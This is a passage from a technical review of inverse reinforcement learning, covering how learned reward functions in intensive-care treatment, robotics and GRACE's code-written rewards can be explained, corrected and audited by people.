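| Lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply | Falls sharply above 2 | Better when higher |
| Level of consciousness | Better when higher | Better when lower |
| Oxygen pressure in the blood | Falls sharply above 100 | Better when higher |

Chang and colleagues suspect that fitting a linear model to curved relationships flips the signs of the weights on related measurements. A doctor would immediately reject a reward for deeper coma, but the matching score did not reveal the error.

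Part of the reason is that the training procedure also pushed the policy to copy the clinicians. Without that push, the match for the curves fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. The policies also differed in ways the score didn't show. The linear one gave only fluids, while the one trained on curves gave higher doses than the clinicians did. Chang and colleagues warn that matching recorded actions does not measure how good a learned reward is. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) contains a more extreme case. It defines a reward for ventilation as the sum of three criteria and learns the reward's seven parameters by IRL. The resulting policy agreed with clinicians 99.6% of the time, and the comparison policy 99.7%.

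The main evidence for the curves is that they resemble medical norms. For average blood pressure and lactate, Chang and colleagues compared the curves with a reward that clinicians had designed for an earlier project. For most other measurements, they took normal ranges from health websites, and some of these ranges are doubtful. For example, they list potassium as normal from 2.5 upwards, although doctors usually consider anything below about 3.5 low.

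Some curves also reward dangerous values, such as a systolic (peak) blood pressure of around 200 or too little oxygen in the blood. Chang and colleagues attribute these to artefacts of the model, probably correctly, but they needed medical knowledge to tell an artefact from a discovery. If some doctors really pursue a bad target, an auditor who trusts only the curves that agree with guidelines will dismiss the evidence as an artefact.

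### Asking an intensivist

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, showed a learned reward to a practising intensive care doctor. They had found in interviews that intensivists tend to think in categories, judging a blood pressure as either acceptable or worrying, for example. Their reward therefore divides each of five measurements (average blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate) into low, medium and high, with learned boundaries. It gives a separate value to each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a penalty during training left only about 73 with values worth interpreting.

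A table that assigns a reward to each combination of measurements can represent interactions that a sum of separate curves cannot, such as low blood pressure being worse when urine output is also low. But the table doesn't divide the reward into a part for blood pressure and a part for urine output, so their contributions can't be compared.

The data covered 16,502 patients. The method predicted a treatment's result by looking up similar patients who had received it. This keeps the predictions realistic, but it adjusts for how sick patients were only as far as the measurements show. A model trained only to copy clinicians matched 74% of their actions, compared with 71% for an opaque learned reward and 64% for the readable one.

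The doctor agreed with much of what he saw. High blood pressure and urine output earned high rewards, and he confirmed that these are the goals of giving fluids and vasopressors. He had expected the boundary for low blood pressure to be higher than the learned value of about 47, but thought 47 could make sense as a level to avoid, because a doctor might act at 55 to prevent a fall to 47. He objected when the reward prioritized creatinine, a marker of kidney function, over blood pressure, because these treatments do little to change creatinine.

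He objected to the small and intermediate rewards, and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez found that the order of these rewards also changed from one training run to the next. The extreme rewards, which he accepted, stayed much the same. This pattern gives some reason to trust both his judgement and the extreme rewards. However, he was only one reviewer, the researchers had already chosen the five measurements in consultation with clinicians, and he did not see a deliberately wrong reward for comparison. His approval shows that an expert found the account plausible. He could not confirm that it matched the doctors' actual goals, because the records pool the decisions of many doctors whose reasons he did not know.

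### What the doctor saw and the record left out

Hidden confounding can produce a false account that an expert might well believe. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% in patients who look very ill, and from 15% to 5% in everyone else. Doctors give it only to those who look very ill, but nobody records how patients look. In the database, 40% of patients who got the drug died, compared with 15% of those who didn't, so a model predicts that the drug raises the risk of death by 25 percentage points.

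Yet the doctors keep prescribing the drug. To make that choice look optimal, IRL has to give little weight to survival and a large weight to something the drug improves, such as blood pressure. The chart then makes the doctors appear to value that measurement over their patients' survival. More records of the same kind would not help, and neither would the adjustment that Bica and colleagues use, because it can only balance recorded variables.

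Omitting a goal can distort the inferred goals even when every forecast is correct. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez point out that doctors keep vasopressor doses low to avoid shock caused by the drug. If blood pressure is the only outcome on the list, IRL will infer that doctors care little about it, because they often raise it less than they could.

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, a 2026 study of 47,144 intensive care stays, shows the risk of having an agent act on an incomplete list of goals. The researchers wrote the rewards themselves. When they rewarded only pain relief, the agent learned to choose actions associated with higher mortality up to 30 days after discharge. Its choices were associated with lower mortality when they also rewarded survival. Pain relief is a real goal of sedation, so a clinician who reviewed the first reward might have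 found nothing wrong with the one goal it included.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to measure how much information may be missing from a record. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the database omits blood pressure. Ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that doctors choose the wrong treatment a quarter of the time.

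The method first learns one reward for all patients. It then holds that reward fixed and searches for the smallest adjustments to each patient's reward that would make the recorded treatments look close to optimal. The average size of these adjustments indicates how much relevant information could be missing if the doctors were experts acting well.

The measure behaved sensibly in simulation. It came to 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact controlled the behaviour and 2.7 when two independent facts did. Benac and colleagues then applied it to the treatment of low blood pressure in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the hospital database:

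| What the method could see | Match before adjustment | Match after | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55% | 91% | 13.6 |
| All recorded measurements | 63% | 89% | 5.6 |

The higher match after adjustment is weak evidence that anything was missing, because the method can set as many as 120 numbers for each stay and could fit many kinds of inconsistency. The size of the adjustment is more informative, because it fell by more than half when the researchers restored useful measurements they had hidden and barely changed when they restored only weak ones. The remaining 5.6 might reflect bedside observations that nobody recorded, differences between doctors, or mistakes. Benac and colleagues assume it reflects missing information, but their method cannot identify that information.

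Two of the same researchers had earlier worked from the opposite assumption. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024), Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a consensus reward from the treatment of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. They scored each patient's treatment by how far it fell short of the best available under that reward, removed the worst-scoring half, and relearned the reward from the rest. They interpret large departures from the consensus as poor decisions. In the sepsis data, replacing those decisions increased the learned reward significantly more for Black patients than for white patients.

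That could be evidence of unequal care. But the same gap could appear if the records left out more of what doctors knew about Black patients, or if those patients more often had conditions that justified unusual treatment. An auditor would need to rule out these explanations before accusing anyone. The learned reward cannot rule them out, because the method used that same reward to judge the decisions. The same caution applies to *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024), which infers clinicians' intentions to find differences in care.

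As Benac and colleagues say, the choice between the two readings depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors more. Other kinds of evidence could help decide. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns treatment goals from preferences expressed in written clinical narratives, which may mention things that no monitor measures. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) criticises treating a clinician's departure from a learned policy as an error, and instead uses clinicians' overrides of an AI system's recommendations to correct the system. But an override is only an action, so it is as ambiguous as the original records unless the clinician also gives a reason.

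## Robots and simulated agents whose users can reject or correct a learned reward

A clinician may have good reasons to dispute an explanation of her treatment decisions, but her objection can correct the explanation only if the method can use it. Several groups have given robots and simulated agents a way to use such objections. The system displays its learned reward, a user accepts or rejects it, and each rejection becomes data for the next estimate. The tests so far took place in simulations, laboratories or online surveys, so they don't show how well people would correct a reward in a hospital or on a public road.

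### How a rejection changes the reward

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, describe a self-driving car that learns from recorded drives in which the driver always stops for a person walking dogs. The recordings contain no dogs on their own, so they fit several rewards that disagree about a stray dog. With invented figures, and a cost of 2 points for the delay of stopping, three of these rewards might be:

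| Reward | Weight on people | Weight on dogs | Stopping for both | Stopping for a dog alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 10 | 0 | 8 | −2 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Dogs only | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The method starts from pairs of trajectories in which someone has ranked one above the other. Neither trajectory has to be ideal. If τ₁ ranks above τ₂, the probability of that ranking under a reward R is

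$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}}$$

where β is how reliably the rankings follow the reward. A drive that stops for the person and dog scores 8 under all three rewards, and a drive that doesn't stop scores 0. The three rewards therefore stay tied however many drives of this kind the car learns from.

To break the tie, a tester picks a state from the recordings and asks for an explanation of the reward there. The system displays the value of the most probable reward in that state and how much each feature contributes to it. One way to measure the contributions is to take the gradient, which is how fast the reward changes as each feature increases. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the list of weights. If the most probable reward is "people only", the tester sees 10 for people and 0 for dogs,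 and rejects the explanation. The car behaves correctly in this state, but the explanation shows how it would treat a dog alone, which it has never encountered.

After a rejection, the tester can write out the correct figures. More realistically, the system displays the explanation for a second candidate reward, and the tester picks whichever of the two is closer to the right reasoning. The system then updates the probability of every reward:

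$$P(R \mid D, C) \propto P(C \mid R)\,P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

D is the set of ranked trajectories and C is the set of the tester's answers. P(C | R) is zero for any reward that contradicts an answer and the same for all the others. Suppose the second explanation comes from "both" and the tester prefers it. If the system measures closeness by the angle between two lists of weights, this answer eliminates every reward whose weight on dogs is less than about 41% of its weight on people, including "people only" but not "dogs only". If "dogs only" becomes the most probable reward, the next explanation shows 0 for people, and the tester rejects it too. The loop ends when the current reward passes every test.

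For rewards learned by a neural network, the method adds a penalty to the training objective for explanations that disagree with the tester's answers, rather than eliminating candidates outright. An earlier workshop paper by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, *REVEALE*, also let the tester give no answer, and kept a score for the best reward found so far.

### What the guarantees require

Mahmud and colleagues prove that the surviving rewards agree with every ranking and pass every test, provided β is large enough for the rankings to count as certain. These rewards may still not match what the tester wants in untested states.

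For rewards that are weighted sums, they also calculate how much feedback is enough. A single correct gradient written by the tester settles the reward completely. That is true but not very useful, since a tester who can write out all the weights has no need of IRL. Choosing between two explanations is easier, and each choice between randomly generated explanations removes half of the remaining candidates on average. To remove x% of them takes

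$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

choices, so seven are enough to remove 99%. But 1% of the candidates can still be a varied group. If a reward has five weights and the range of each shrinks by the same proportion, the remaining 1% still covers about 40% of the original range for every weight. In the experiments, accuracy on linear rewards reached its maximum only with 64 choices.

The proofs assume that every answer is correct and that the tester and the system use the same standard of similarity. For linear rewards, a single wrong choice can permanently eliminate the right reward, because no later answer can raise its probability above zero. The algorithm also treats an approved explanation as exactly right, so a tester who accepts weights of 6 for people and 4 for dogs as close enough has fixed that ratio, even if she would have preferred equal weights.

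### Misleading coincidences in five simulated worlds

The researchers tested the method in five small worlds whose training data contained gaps or misleading coincidences. In WaterWorld, water always lay in the same squares during training, so the agent could learn to avoid the squares instead of the water. In LavaLand, the training data contained no lava. In a road-navigation task, roads with a good mobile signal also tended to have bad accident records. Adding more ranked trajectories stopped helping after 128 for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks, because the new ones had the same gaps.

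The average rewards in new test layouts, over 60 random runs, were:

| Method | WaterWorld | DogWalk | LavaLand | Road navigation | CoinRush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL without explanations | −6.33 | −4.19 | −7.72 | −6.20 | 0.00 |
| Choices between gradients | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −4.41 | 29.11 |
| Choices between saliency maps | 2.00 | −15.6 | −5.50 | −4.51 | 28.57 |
| Agent given the true reward | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.58 | 29.34 |

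Gradients brought the agent close to the best possible score in four of the five worlds. In road navigation, they also raised the worst result from −24.0 to −4.7.

The saliency maps used the same gradients without their signs. In DogWalk, this made the agent do much worse than one that received no feedback on explanations. A tester could confirm that dogs mattered, but could not see whether the car gained or lost points for hitting them. An explanation without signs leaves up to 2ᵈ candidates for a reward with d weights, or 32 for five weights. An auditor who sees only the importance of each component has the same problem.

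These results are good evidence that correct answers about explanations can repair a reward. They provide little evidence about whether people would give correct answers, because Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants. A person would have had to judge 64 pairs of explanations for each linear reward and 256 for each neural network.

Yuan et al. (2022) tested a system that explained its decisions to people while using their feedback to infer how much they valued each of several goals. They concluded from psychological experiments that people and robots can come to understand each other in real time during complex cooperative tasks.

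Users also need to know whether a correction worked. Solomon and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to this than to how agents learn from feedback, and they cite a warning that feedback can introduce unwanted behaviour. Their experiment used policies trained in advance, so it tested whether people recognise an improvement, not whether their feedback produces one. After each update, a critique loop could also show users the kind of side-by-side comparison that helped the participants.

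### Telling people what a robot is unsure about

Some users may find it easier to show a robot what they want than to judge a list of weights. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presented a method in which the robot names a feature it has too little information about, and the user responds with new demonstrations.

Their example is a robot arm that learns to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person guiding it concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. To model this, the researchers extend maximum-entropy IRL by giving each feature an attention level a as well as a weight w:

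$$P(\zeta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i a_i w_i f_i(\zeta)\Big)$$

The probability of a trajectory depends only on the product of attention a and weight w. A weight of 4 with attention of 0.1 predicts the same demonstrations as a weight of 0.4 with full attention, so more demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. How much variation counts as a lot depends on the feature, so the method first simulates many robots, some of which pursue the feature and some of which ignore it, and records how much the feature varies in each case. It then works out which set of neglected features best accounts for the variation in the real demonstrations. A language model (GPT-5.2 in the simulations) narrows the list beforehand to features that a typical person would consider relevant. Finally, the robot gives a message such as "I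 am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations.

The method assigns high attention to the named feature and low attention to the others when it learns from the new demonstrations, and does the reverse for the original ones. This matters because a person who concentrates on the laptop may let the cup tilt, and ordinary IRL would infer from the tilting that the cup doesn't need to stay upright.

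Twelve people tried this with a real Franka arm, which they moved by hand. The researchers told them all four objectives in advance: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. Each participant took part in three conditions, in varying order. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance. In another, it first carried out the best motion under its current reward. In the third, it named the neglected feature. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks, one with too little information about people and one with too little about the laptop.

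| Condition | Change in reward | Workload score | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Robot shows its motion | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

The change in reward measures how much better or worse the robot's chosen motions became, as a fraction of the range of possible rewards. The additional demonstrations helped on average only when the feature was named, and this condition differed significantly from each of the others (p < .001). But the improvement was only about 2% of the range. Neither workload nor preference differed significantly.

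Most of the advantage seems to come from how the method used the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues removed the attention levels, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When they applied the attention levels in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. They argue that this second comparison unfairly favours the other conditions, since the robot can only assume that people attended to a feature if it has told them to. That is a reasonable defence of the whole method, but while the study supports naming a feature and adjusting the learning accordingly, it gives only weak evidence that the demonstrations themselves were more informative.

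The explanations did change what people tried to do. When the robot named a feature, participants reported emphasising only that feature in 12 of 24 tasks. After watching the robot's motion, they reported doing so in one of 24 tasks, and in nine they emphasised only other features. Watching a robot make a mistake evidently doesn't always show people which part of its reward is wrong. Some participants still preferred to watch because they found a concrete motion easier to correct.

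The researchers always named the correct feature, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong. In that case, the attention levels could do harm, because the method would discount what people had been careful about. Participants also couldn't say that a feature didn't matter to them. Merker and colleagues suggest letting people do this before the robot asks for more demonstrations.

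### Which descriptions of a reward people understand

A user has to understand a reward in order to correct it. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, planned an experiment to compare six ways of describing one:

- the full list of features and weights
- a shorter list of the most important features
- abstractions, which combine several features into one
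- examples of the best and worst trajectories
- the agent's behaviour in a few important states
- Q-values split by component, as in reward bars

They also proposed four tests of understanding. Two cover the reward itself. In one, people describe how the robot decides, and in the other, they pick the features it uses from a longer list and give them weights. The remaining two cover behaviour, with people choosing between trajectories in one and producing the best trajectory they can in the other.

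*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that rewards with more features were harder to understand and increased workload. Showing people the reward directly worked well whether it had few features or many, but giving them full or nearly full information increased their workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than any method except showing the reward directly, and they reduced workload when the reward was complex. If the final experiment kept the six planned formats, reward bars were among the methods that abstractions outperformed.

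*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) found a similar trade-off in experiments that also varied how many tasks people had to do at once. A statistical analysis of the tests of understanding separated knowing an agent's features and weights from knowing what behaviour they lead to. Someone can therefore be right about an agent's priorities and still predict its actions badly, as many people did in the strategy game with reward bars.

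A good abstraction has to group things with similar values. Suppose four squares on a map are worth −1, −0.8, 0.8 and 1. Grouping the two bad squares and the two good ones gives averages of −0.9 and 0.9, and the mean squared error from using these averages is only 0.01. Pairing −1 with 1 and −0.8 with 0.8 also gives two groups, but both average 0, so the map no longer shows which squares are better, and the error is 0.82.

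Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, call this error distortion. They measure complexity as the number of bits that the groups carry about the original squares, which is one bit for either map. Their software searches for groupings Z of the features X that maximise

$$I(Y;Z) - \lambda I(X;Z)$$

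where the first term is the information the groups keep about the reward Y, the second is their complexity, and λ sets how heavily complexity counts against them.

In an online test of these maps, 51 people ranked features by reward and tried to find the best route across a five-by-five grid. Some maps grouped squares by reward and others by position, so that complexity and distortion could vary separately. On a grid with random rewards, people ranked features less accurately as distortion rose (a correlation of −0.83) and chose worse routes (−0.68). Workload rose with complexity (0.53). On a grid where rewards changed smoothly, the results for ranking and route choice were similar, but the link between complexity and workload was weaker and not significant by itself (0.23, p = .13).

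In a second experiment, 47 people collected coloured samples whose value depended on how much blue they contained. Lower distortion again helped people rank features, but it did not significantly improve their routes. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the displays in this experiment were harder to read.

These are strong results for small, static rewards, but an audit could not safely rely on low distortion. Distortion is an average, so a rare hazard adds little to it. If a group contains 19 squares worth 0 and one worth −1, the map shows the whole group as −0.05. Its distortion is only 0.05, so it looks accurate, but an auditor could not use it to find the hazardous square.

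### A structured search for faults

Military units use after-action reviews to work out what happened in an exercise or mission, and why. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues adapted this procedure for people assessing an AI agent, because assessors may judge the same agent differently if each uses their own approach. The review has seven steps, and assessors repeat some of them for every decision they examine. They record what happened, say why they think it happened, and decide what should change.

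In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested whether the AAR/AI procedure helps people find faults in an agent that plays a strategy game. People who followed the procedure did significantly better than people who didn't on both precision (the share of reported faults that were real) and recall (the share of real faults they found). This test is more relevant to auditing than one in which people describe an agent.

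The faults were in the agent's reasoning about the game. For example, AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) describes an agent that treats damaged bases as sometimes repairable, although the game does not allow repairs. Alan Fern, one of the researchers, says people who are not AI experts can spot violations of common sense like this one. He also says success varied widely when people could explore the agent however they liked. XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)* describes a tool for finding problems in two of the agent's several neural networks, partly through summaries of a whole game.

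It is unclear whether the interface also split the agent's values by type of reward, so the result supports structured reviews but should not count as evidence for reward decomposition. An auditor could apply the same steps to a chart of reward components, but that combination needs to be tested separately.

*Beyond Value* (2022) adds a tool for investigating questionable inferences in an agent's planning. When a user notices one, she can write a rule that searches for similar cases. She can also check whether an inference stays the same when it should. AI researchers who used the tool on a strategy-game agent found previously unknown flaws. Searching for similar cases helps distinguish a single odd forecast from a systematic fault, which is hard to do by looking at one decision at a time.

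### A proposal for rewards that people can edit

Many earlier IRL methods train a policy and a reward together, so correcting the reward often means training again. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes learning the reward from expert data alone, before training any agent. People could then inspect the reward, edit it and reuse it for other agents. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no experiments on the complete system.

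In the proposal, a model gives each state a score L(s) for how closely it resembles the expert data, and a separate function g turns the score into a reward:

$$R(s) = g(L(s))$$

A team of automated agents would search this reward for errors and group similar ones, so that an expert could correct many with one decision. The system would then check each correction for new faults, rerun tests of behaviour that was already good, and ask a person for final approval.

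Under the proposal, users can change g, add corrective examples, or alter the model's internal parameters. Changing g is simplest, but g always increases, so a state with a higher score keeps a higher reward. If the model wrongly scores a dangerous state above a safe one, changing g can shrink the difference in reward but can't reverse it. Reversing it requires one of the other two edits. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that simple models based on stored examples are easy to edit locally but work poorly with complex data, whereas editing a deep network can damage things it had already learned. They suggest building the reward from separate modules, so that people could inspect and repair one at a time.

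The effect of an edit also depends on how the agent uses the reward. For most agents, Malomgré and Simoens would add the edited reward as potential-based shaping, so an edit could affect how the agent learns but not which policy is best. For agents that are already unsafe, they would use the reward as a penalty instead, so an edit could change which policy is best.

A more basic objection is that an action's resemblance to expert data is a poor measure of whether it is desirable. Emergency stops, like crashes, may be rare in recordings of good driving, even though stopping is sometimes the right action. The proposed checks might catch such cases, but only if the search for errors includes them.

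### Wrong weights and missing components

People can object to a wrong weight, as the intensive care doctor did with creatinine, because the chart shows it. To notice a missing component, a user has to think of something that isn't on the chart. None of these studies directly compared how often users detect each kind of error, so the claim that missing components are harder to find rests on this reasoning alone.

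LavaLand falls between the two cases. Its training data contained no lava, but lava was on the list of features, so a gradient included a value for it even in states without lava. A tester who sees "lava: 0" can object. A display that left out zeros to save space would hide this error, as would a chart limited to the largest components.

Mahmud and colleagues assume that some combination of the available features can express the intended reward. If lava were missing from those features, no explanation would include it and no correction could add it. A user's objections could only shift weight among the wrong features. Similarly, a car that cannot detect dogs might learn to stop wherever people usually walk them. The resulting reward could pass every test and still fail when a dog appears somewhere else.

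Merker and colleagues' robot can also ask only about features on its list, and a language model may have removed some features from that list because most people would not care about them. Sanneman and Shah's proposed tests measure whether people know which features a robot uses, not whether they notice that it leaves out one it should use. An auditor could ask users to write down their concerns before they see the chart, then compare those concerns with the chart. This would prevent the chart from suggesting answers, but it would not help with concerns that nobody thinks of.

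A user's corrections also mean different things in training and in auditing. Mahmud and colleagues want a reward that matches the tester's intentions, so the tester's disagreement is evidence that the reward is wrong. When an auditor examines an existing agent, a reward she dislikes may accurately describe what the agent pursues. If her rejection changed the inferred reward, each round of corrections would make the explanation more acceptable to her and possibly less accurate about the agent. She should use her objections to decide what to test or retrain, and change the explanation only when the agent's behaviour or internal workings contradict it.

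## GRACE: learned rewards written as readable code

People can correct a learned reward more easily if they can read it, edit it and run it again. *GRACE* (short for "Generating Rewards As CodE"; Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer rewards from demonstrations and write them as Python programs. Unlike a list of weights, a program can express conditions, such as giving points for reaching a ball only if the robot is facing it.

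Language models were already writing reward programs, but from task descriptions. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) gives Eureka as the standard example. Eureka reads the environment's source code and a task description, writes a reward, and revises it using statistics from training. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. But Sapora and colleagues point out that Eureka also needs the true reward to judge its attempts. An auditor studying an unfamiliar agent doesn't have the true reward, so a method that infers rewards from behaviour is closer to what she needs.

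### How failures lead to new code

GRACE starts with two sets of trajectories, one from an expert and one from an agent that acts at random. A language model, usually GPT-4o, reads some of the expert trajectories and writes a first batch of programs. Each program should give high rewards to expert states and low rewards to all others. If the task has a definite end, such as opening a door, only states that complete it count as expert states.

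A formula borrowed from adversarial IRL gives each program r a score, called its fitness:

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[\log(1-D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s)=\frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

D is the estimated probability that state s came from the expert, and π is the probability that the current policy takes the action. If π is 0.5, a program that gives 2 points to expert states and −2 to the others has a fitness of about −0.3, while one that gives 0 to every state has a fitness of about −1.5. The best possible fitness is 0.

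Most IRL methods improve a reward by nudging its weights, but nobody can nudge a program in the same way. GRACE uses an evolutionary search instead:

1. It picks a program from the current population, favouring those with high fitness.
2. It sends the language model that program's code, some of the states the program scored badly, and the reward it gave each of them.
3. The language model writes a new version to fix the errors.
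4. GRACE scores the new versions and keeps the best programs, old or new.

The standard settings were a population of 20 programs and 100 generations.

Sapora and colleagues show how a reward program changed in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". An early version gave 100 points if the agent was within one square of the target or if the target had vanished from the grid. The language model added the vanishing rule to cover objects that the agent had picked up, but the rule would also give 100 points on a grid that never contained a ball. A later version gave 100 points only if the target was in the square directly in front of the agent.

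A program may distinguish an expert from a random agent and still reward something pointless. To look for such flaws, GRACE can train an agent on the best program, add the agent's trajectories to the negative examples, and search again. The researchers did this ten times in their robot simulations but not in their other experiments. Repeating the search this way works best early on, because a well-trained agent's trajectories are no longer good examples of what to avoid.

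When agents learned slowly, the researchers also asked the language model to add rewards for progress. Adversarial IRL has a separate term to keep these shaping rewards out of the learned reward, but GRACE's formula does not. A finished program can therefore mix rewards for the expert's goals with rewards for progress toward them, though a reader can often tell the two apart from the code.

### A reward for setting a timer

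One of the published programs rewards an agent for setting a timer in Android's Clock app. A simplified version is:

```python
def reward(screen, instruction):
    goal = parse_requested_time(instruction)
    score = 0
    if timer_tab_selected(screen):
        score += 0.2
    typed = extract_timer_components(screen)
    if typed is None:
        return score
    if typed == goal:
        return 100
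    score += 0.7 * share_of_leading_digits_correct(typed, goal)
    return score
```

For the instruction "set a timer for 5 minutes", it gives these rewards:

| Screen | Correct tab | Leading digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Timer tab, 00h 00m 00s | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Timer tab, 00h 00m 05s | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Timer tab, 00h 00m 50s | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Timer tab, 00h 05m 00s | replaced | replaced | 100 |
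| Timer tab, 00h 50m 00s | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The components here are the points for the tab, the digits and the finished timer. Most of the functions are not components, because they only read the screen or the instruction. The program doesn't quite sum the components, because the 100 points for a finished timer replace the other rewards. An analyst drawing reward bars for a finished timer could assign all 100 points to success, or 99.8 to success and 0.2 to the tab, and either chart would account for the full reward.

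The instruction also specifies part of the goal, the five-minute duration, so the program only has to infer from behaviour what counts as setting a timer.

When one BabyAI program had to cover several tasks, the language model began to reuse functions. Sapora and colleagues tracked four of them: `agent_pos`, `is_target`, `go_to_reward` and `Goal`. To judge by its name, `go_to_reward` returns points and could be used in any task that involves reaching something, while `agent_pos` and `is_target` are helpers. `Goal` summarises a set of goals, and the program used it heavily after the language model reorganised the code at generation 30. The language model added far fewer new functions after generation 10. Reuse helps an auditor because correcting a shared function corrects it for every task that depends on it.

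### How well the programs work

The most detailed test used 20 BabyAI levels, with expert demonstrations from a program that solves them optimally. An accuracy of 1.00 means every expert state received a higher reward than every negative one. With eight negative trajectories per level, average accuracy on withheld trajectories rose from 0.59 with one demonstration to 0.70 with two, 0.81 with four and 1.00 with eight.

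The researchers then trained agents on the programs. They compared them with agents trained on the true reward and with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses a neural network's judgement of how expert-like a state is as the reward. Success rates on some of the levels were:

| BabyAI level | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
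| Open a door in a given location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Open two doors in order | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Sort balls by colour (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-task | 95% | 31% | 92% |

GRACE did at least as well as the true reward on 16 of the 20 levels, and GAIL never beat GRACE. GRACE could outperform the true reward because its programs also gave points for progress. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GAIL, because its network had to interpret images, while GRACE's programs read a grid with the type and colour of every object already encoded.

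Sapora and colleagues invented three of the levels in case the language model had seen the others in training. Agents rarely or never solved two of these even with the true reward, so the results on those two tell us little about GRACE. On the third, the agent had to open the door that matched a key, and agents did much worse with GRACE's reward than with the true one, despite GRACE's perfect accuracy. The program may have rewarded the wrong thing or guided the agent badly. So there is little evidence that GRACE can infer a goal its language model has not seen before.

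GRACE also got some goals wrong. For the two-door task, it often proposed rewards that ignored the order of the doors. For the sorting task, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. Sapora and colleagues say a suitable negative example easily fixes such errors, but someone first has to realise the example is missing.

The Android experiment used 12 human demonstrations of setting a timer and eight for each of two stopwatch tasks, with a fifth of them kept for testing. Accuracy again reached 1.00, but the test was easy because the roughly 800 negative trajectories came from other apps, and a program that only recognised the Clock app could have rejected most of them. The language model could also discard expert states it considered irrelevant, so it had some influence over the standard by which GRACE judged its programs. In AndroidWorld,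 a simulator for phone tasks, success stayed between about 68% and 72% throughout training with either GRACE's reward or the true one, a range too small to show much about the quality of the reward.

The robot tasks used the physics simulator MuJoCo. The average scores were:

| Robot | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | Adversarial IRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
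| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE was competitive except on the humanoid. The researchers think the language model struggled to interpret the humanoid's state, which is a long list of numbers. They do not report how many demonstrations GRACE used for these tasks, so the table is not evidence that it needs fewer.

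### What an auditor can learn from the code

An auditor can run the timer program on any screen without training an agent. She might notice that a fifty-minute timer earns 0.9 points when the user asked for five minutes, because its first three digits are correct. A worse fault in the full code is that one of the patterns it uses to read the time ignores hours, so a screen with the text "1 hour 5 minutes 0 seconds" would earn all 100 points. She could correct the pattern and rerun the program on the demonstrations to see what else changed, but an agent trained on the old program would still need retraining.

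Function names are less reliable. The full program never calls its function `_is_timer_running`, although the name suggests the reward depends on whether the timer has started. The function also checks only for a button labelled "Pause", which a running stopwatch might have too. The program gives 100 points as soon as the digits are correct, and a comment in the code says so.

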